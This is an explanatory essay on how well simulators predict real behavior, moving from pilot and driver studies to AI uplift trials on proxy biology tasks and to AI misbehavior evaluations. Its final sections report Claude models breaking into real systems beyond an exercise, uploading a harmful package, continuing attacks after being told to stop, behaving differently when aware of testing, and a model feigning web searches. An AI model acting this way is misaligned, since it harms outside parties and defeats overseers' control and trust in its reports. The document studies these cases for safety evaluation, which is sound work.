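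It is also unclear how much of the noncompliance is risk-taking. A pilot who ignores an advisory because the other aircraft is in sight has made a choice, but may be watching the wrong aircraft. Other pilots may be confused. *Training pilots for collision avoidance* describes pilots who were unsure what the system had advised when its advice conflicted with other traffic information. In that study, practice with conflicting instructions in a simulator increased compliance.

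Routine flight data can also improve computer models of collision risk. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, note that in existing models pilots are equally likely to respond to an advisory in every encounter. Because a single average can hide dangerous encounters, they used radar recordings to build a model in which the chance of a response depends on the encounter.

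Suppose half of all encounters are easy and half are hard. Pilots follow 90 percent of advisories in the easy ones and 30 percent in the hard ones, an average of 60 percent. If they don't follow an advisory, the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 in an easy encounter and 1 in 1,000 in a hard one. There will be about 3.6 collisions per 10,000 encounters. A model with 60 percent compliance in every encounter predicts only 2.2, because it overestimates compliance in the hard encounters, where not following an advisory is more dangerous. A simulator could therefore reproduce average compliance and still lead researchers to underestimate the risk.

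### Continuing an unstable approach

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast, too high or off the runway's centerline shortly before landing. The crew can either go around, which means abandoning the landing and trying again, or continue and try to correct the problem. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* describes an experiment on how far an approach can deviate before pilots can no longer make a normal landing. It used three level D simulators, the highest standard, with six two-person airline crews in each. Both members of each crew flew approaches from 55 starting conditions that varied in height, speed, descent rate and alignment with the runway.

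The starting conditions mainly affected how far along the runway the aircraft touched down and how fast it was sinking. Errors in speed mattered most. The pilots also rated how risky the approaches and landings seemed.

This experiment measured what happened when crews tried to land from a bad position, not how often they would choose to continue the approach on an ordinary working day. Evans drew a similar distinction between what drivers can do and what they do. Because the crews flew only in simulators, the experiment did not test whether their performance, or the effects of the starting conditions on it, would be the same in real flight. The DC-10 results are a reason to check the sink rates in particular, even though the simulators in this experiment were much better.

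Flight recordings could provide the missing comparison between simulators and actual flight. Researchers could select real approaches in which the aircraft was, for example, 15 knots too fast at 500 feet, and reproduce the same conditions in a simulator. They could then compare the sink rate at touchdown and the share of crews who went around. They would need to repeat this at several speeds to test whether excess speed has the same effect on these measures in the simulator as in flight, as well as whether the measures match at a given speed.

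Even then, the crews in the recordings might differ from those in the simulator. In an experiment, researchers put every crew in the same bad position, but in ordinary flying, less careful crews may get into that position more often. If those crews are also more likely to continue the approach, the go-around rate will be lower in the recordings than in the simulator, even if each crew behaves the same way in both. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing the crews whose flights they had recorded. They would still have to tell the crews about the experiment, and crews who know that researchers are watching may be more willing to go around.

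### Approval for training is not proof of validity

Pilots can now use an approved flight simulator to qualify on a new type of airliner without ever having flown the real aircraft, according to an article for the Flight Safety Foundation by Richard Ranaudo, a former NASA research pilot. But a simulator that teaches a skill well can still give a poor estimate of how someone will perform in the air, let alone how much risk that person will take.

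The US Federal Aviation Administration had approved the DC-10 simulator for teaching landings. Nine of the 19 pilots who trained only in the simulator landed the real aircraft consistently well, as did ten of the 13 who had also practiced in the aircraft. Simulator training worked for some pilots, but pilots' sink rates in the simulator did not predict which ones.

*The Relationship Between Fidelity and Learning in Aviation Training and Assessment* (Noble, 2002) describes a 1982 military experiment by Laughery, Ditzian and Houtman on trainees who operated a tanker aircraft's refueling boom, a rigid pipe that the operator steers into another aircraft in flight. One group practiced in a ground trainer, and a control group received only a briefing. Both groups then tried to refuel real aircraft.

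Everyone who practiced refueling an F-4 fighter in the trainer qualified there, but only 10 of 19 qualified in the air, compared with 2 of 10 in the control group. The groups were small, but the trainer seems to have helped. However, its 100 percent pass rate was nearly double the rate in the air, and because everyone passed, its results could not be used to predict which nine would fail in the air.

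With a C-5 cargo plane, all the trainees and everyone in the control group qualified in the air. The task was apparently easy for people who had already learned to refuel a B-52 bomber. The trainees' results appeared to match the trainer perfectly, but even a poor simulator can predict success when nobody fails. Noble argues that a device needs validation if it is meant to predict performance, but not if it is used only to teach.

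Approval is also weaker evidence for dangerous situations than for normal flight. After a fatal crash near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, US law required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Ranaudo explains that manufacturers often lacked the flight data to model a stall accurately. They could instead use a model of that type of aircraft's typical behavior, which test pilots then judged. This evaluation can establish that a simulated stall is realistic enough for training, but it provides no evidence about how close to a stall pilots will fly when they believe a mistake could kill them.

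Using a real aircraft as the simulator can make the test more realistic. Ranaudo describes a modified Learjet whose computer makes it handle like another aircraft. In research for the US Navy, test pilots and airline pilots practiced recovering from the same dangerous positions in the Learjet and in a NASA ground simulator. Ground training improved their skills, but they needed training in the Learjet to reach a satisfactory standard.

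Researchers could use such an aircraft to compare risky choices as well as skills. But a safety pilot sits beside the participant and can take over at any moment, so the participant may still accept more risk than when flying alone.

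## Reading success rates from simulated misuse tasks

Researchers cannot ask people to make a biological weapon to test whether artificial intelligence (AI) would help them, so they use simulated misuse tasks, which are harmless or contained tasks that stand in for steps of a harmful project. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how often people succeed at these tasks with and without AI help. Like a driving experiment, the trial gives a level for each group (the share who succeed) and an effect (the difference between those shares).

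For some decisions, knowing the effect is enough. A company that wants to know whether its new AI model helps people more than its old one can give each model to a different group and compare the results. But a health agency deciding how much to spend on preparing for a deliberate outbreak also needs to know the level, because the number of attempts likely to succeed is the number of people who try multiplied by the share who succeed. If AI doubles a success rate of 10 percent, it adds 1,000 successes for every 10,000 people who try, compared with one if it doubles a rate of 0.01 percent.

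### A laboratory trial with novices

By early 2025, AI systems did very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model that answers questions well may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

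The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could search the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five harmless tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

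These are the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The success rates for four of the single tasks are derived from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
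| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although cell growing came close (p = 0.059). For the core tasks, the interval for the ratio includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling, so AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues estimate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

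Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the main outcome could hardly distinguish between the groups. Partial progress is more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The 22 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

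Almost no one expected the absolute success rates that the trial found. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rate in the AI group was about a fifth of that 27 percent forecast. The trial's intervals exclude the predicted difference of 15 percentage points but not the predicted ratio of 2.25, so the forecasters were clearly wrong about AI's effect only when it is expressed as a difference.

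The results are for models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that advanced AI could do.

Trials on a computer are cheaper but cover less of the work. They can't measure whether someone can keep cells alive, for example. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a computer trial with two groups of biology novices. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer tasks that involved coding. Most of the 47 completed only one task each, so each task's success rate must be based on few people.

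### Carrying a result over to the real world

Suppose a trial finds that 10 percent of people succeed without AI and 20 percent succeed with it. Suppose also that only 1 percent of people who tried the real project without AI would succeed. The real success rate with AI then depends on what stays the same between the trial and the real world:

| What stays the same | Value in the trial | Real success rate with AI | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
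|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 20 / 10 = 2 | 2% | 10 |
| Odds ratio | (20/80) / (10/90) = 2.25 | About 2.2% | About 12 |
| Difference | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 11% | 100 |
| Order only | 20 is more than 10 | More than 1% | More than 0 |

The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. In the real world without AI, they are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 2.25 gives 2.25 to 99, which is a success rate of about 2.2 percent. The ratio of success rates and the odds ratio are nearly equal when success is rare, but only the odds ratio can be held constant at every success rate. If the real rate without AI were 60 percent, a constant ratio would double it to an impossible 120 percent with AI, while a constant odds ratio would raise it to 77 percent.

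The trial cannot show which row is right, because every row fits its results exactly. A larger trial would not help. Choosing between 2 and 11 percent requires real-world data or a good reason to think that one of these quantities stays the same.

There is a reason to expect a constant ratio if the trial covers only some of the steps in the real project:

real success = success at the tested steps × success at the omitted steps

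If 10% of people can do the omitted steps, with or without AI, the real success rate is 10% × 10% = 1% without AI and 20% × 10% = 2% with it. If AI also doubles success on the omitted steps, the real rate with AI is 20% × 20% = 4%.

The formula also assumes that people who can do the tested steps are no better than others at the omitted ones. Suppose that only the most skilled 1 percent of people can do the omitted steps, and that all of them can do the tested steps without help. AI then helps many other people complete the tested steps, but none of them can finish the project because they can't do the omitted steps. The real rate stays at 1 percent, so even the prediction of "more than 1 percent" is wrong.

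The trial by Hong and colleagues offers weak evidence that odds ratios are more stable across tasks than percentage-point improvements. Without AI, success rates for growing cells, producing a virus and measuring RNA ranged from 55 down to 7 percent. The improvement with AI ranged from 13.6 down to 3.8 points, but the odds ratios calculated from the same results were 1.79, 1.65 and 1.65. Chance could easily produce this pattern, and AI users did slightly worse at assembling DNA. Driving research also gives little reason to expect any simple rule to hold. For example, the Monash rumble lines cut speed by 2 percent on the road and 8 percent in the simulator.

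The choice of rule matters even more when the trial's result is uncertain. If the real success rate without AI is 1 percent, the trial's interval for the ratio implies a rate with AI of 0.2 to 2.6 percent, while its interval for the difference implies a rate of 0 to 7.9 percent.

Forecasters seem to expect overall risk to rise by a smaller factor than success in a trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future version of the trial in which AI multiplied success by five, and linked that result to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One possible reason is that novices with AI would account for only part of the risk. If they accounted for a quarter of it, multiplying that quarter by five would double the total.

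### How far the comparison with simulators holds

Driving simulators mostly measure how much risk people are willing to take, while uplift trials mostly measure what people are able to do. This is Evans's distinction between behavior and performance, and it makes some explanations from driving research less relevant to uplift trials. For example, drivers can decide to stop at a stop sign because they know researchers are watching, but knowing this wouldn't enable a novice to assemble DNA correctly.

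Tests of ability can still give the wrong level of performance, as when the DC-10 pilots landed more softly in the aircraft than in the simulator. Several features of the laboratory trial probably made success easier than it would be in a real project. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to set one up or obtain materials. Hong and colleagues tested the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project, and they simplified some of them, especially the DNA assembly. The AI models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants also did not have to keep their work secret, as someone with a harmful project would.

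Other features made success harder. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, which may motivate people less than a cause they believe in. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about four weeks of full-time work. They could not study outside those hours or ask anyone for advice. The researchers also counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

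Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out. They could also distort the measured effect of AI, because some affect one group more than the other. A ban on asking people for help probably makes AI look more useful than it would be to someone with an expert friend. But 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more skilled users might have gained more from the same models.

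Success rates also depend on where researchers set the passing mark. Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for producing a virus to a fifth of its original value because they could give participants only small amounts of material. They did this before they knew which group had done better, so the change should not have favored either one. But a stricter mark could have lowered both success rates, 18.2 and 11.8 percent.

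Researchers can calibrate a driving simulator with speeds from a real road, but they have no real-world success rate with which to calibrate an uplift trial. People who try to make a weapon and fail rarely announce it, so nobody knows how many have tried. Researchers could check parts of a trial against legitimate work, for example by recording how many beginners in ordinary laboratories learn to grow cells within eight weeks. That would help them judge whether the trial's conditions were unusually easy or hard, but not how often a complete harmful project would succeed.

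Several lessons from driving research apply even without a real success rate. One is to test each skill separately. The simulator in the cannabis study matched on-road driving for weaving but not for car following, and similarly, a high score on virology questions did not mean that a model would help novices assemble DNA. Another is to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Every driver stopped at the simulated flashing lights and almost everyone failed the core laboratory tasks, so both tests left little room to detect an effect.

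A company that wants to claim that its model gives no meaningful help should also use equivalence testing, which means deciding in advance how much help would be meaningful and then checking whether the data rule out that much. The laboratory trial would support the claim if the company had set the limit at a tripling of success on the core tasks, but not if it had set it at a doubling, even though fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

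### When the AI system is the participant

Developers also put AI systems in simulated situations where they could do harm themselves, to test whether they will. These tests are more like driving simulators, because they measure what a system chooses to do. The results may depend on whether the system treats the situation as real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of being tested. This changed the models' behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

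In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages.

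Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated, in the reasoning it writes before acting, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), took such statements largely at face value and attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief. The September assessment withdrew that explanation after experiments in which researchers edited the records of the incidents and had the models continue from there.

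A stated belief about whether the situation was real strongly affected one unreleased research model's behavior. The researchers restarted the model at the point where it had originally recognized a real company and stopped attacking. Without any edit, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of reruns. It backed off in every rerun when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when the statement said the situation was simulated.

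Evidence that its environment was real had much less influence on Claude Mythos 5. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went on to act outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns with or without these signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of reruns.

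A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company but had treated the company as part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior. It accessed the company's system in 69 percent of reruns without the evidence and 67 percent with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero. Making a test more realistic would therefore have changed the research model's behavior but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.7's.

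A model's statements about its situation are also a poor guide to the evidence it has. The researchers showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

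The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident while testing Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it resume the task, it continued the attack in every run. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

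Anthropic and the UK institute each built a set of fully simulated exercises to find out how common such behavior was. Comparing the two is like comparing two driving simulators without any data from the road:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider (UK institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
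| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Among these four models, Claude Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both sets of exercises, and Claude Opus 4.8 came second. The absolute rates differ greatly between the two sets, by a factor of about 100 for Claude Mythos 5.1, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as creating a fake identity. Anthropic also used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behavior. It warns readers to treat the absolute rates with caution, and it does not know how often the conditions that provoke this behavior, such as an impossible task, arise in ordinary use. For the same reason, the Florida researchers could not calculate a crash rate from their staged emergency.

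Järviniemi and colleagues describe two ways such tests can give the wrong level of misbehavior. A model that identifies the setting as simulated may do things it would not do in a real one, which would make the test's estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if the model identifies the exercise as a test of its conduct and behaves better than usual. Students at the simulated US level crossings reported driving both more and less riskily than usual for similar reasons.

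Both problems affected the UK results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that the results from its software tools were fabricated. Claude Mythos 5 mentioned a possible conduct test in only 2 percent of runs, while newer Claude models mentioned one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at recognizing the test.

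More realistic exercises may not solve this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the dangers being tested arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to AI systems. A model with enough information about how developers use it could reasonably infer from the task alone that it may be in a test, even if the details are convincing.

For more ordinary misbehavior, developers can compare simulated rates with real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of a software tool. After the new model's release, they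 counted the same kinds of misbehavior in its real conversations.

The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate of misbehavior would rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself. When the real rate of one kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. In its worst error for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that 1.7 of every 100,000 replies would involve the model misusing its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high.

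Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the software real users had. They could find these errors because they had millions of real conversations, which nobody has for biological attacks. Their method beat a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, partly because many of the real rates had hardly changed.

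Even with plenty of real data, simulations can miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Developers could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, but this would still miss a failure that depends on an ability older models lacked.
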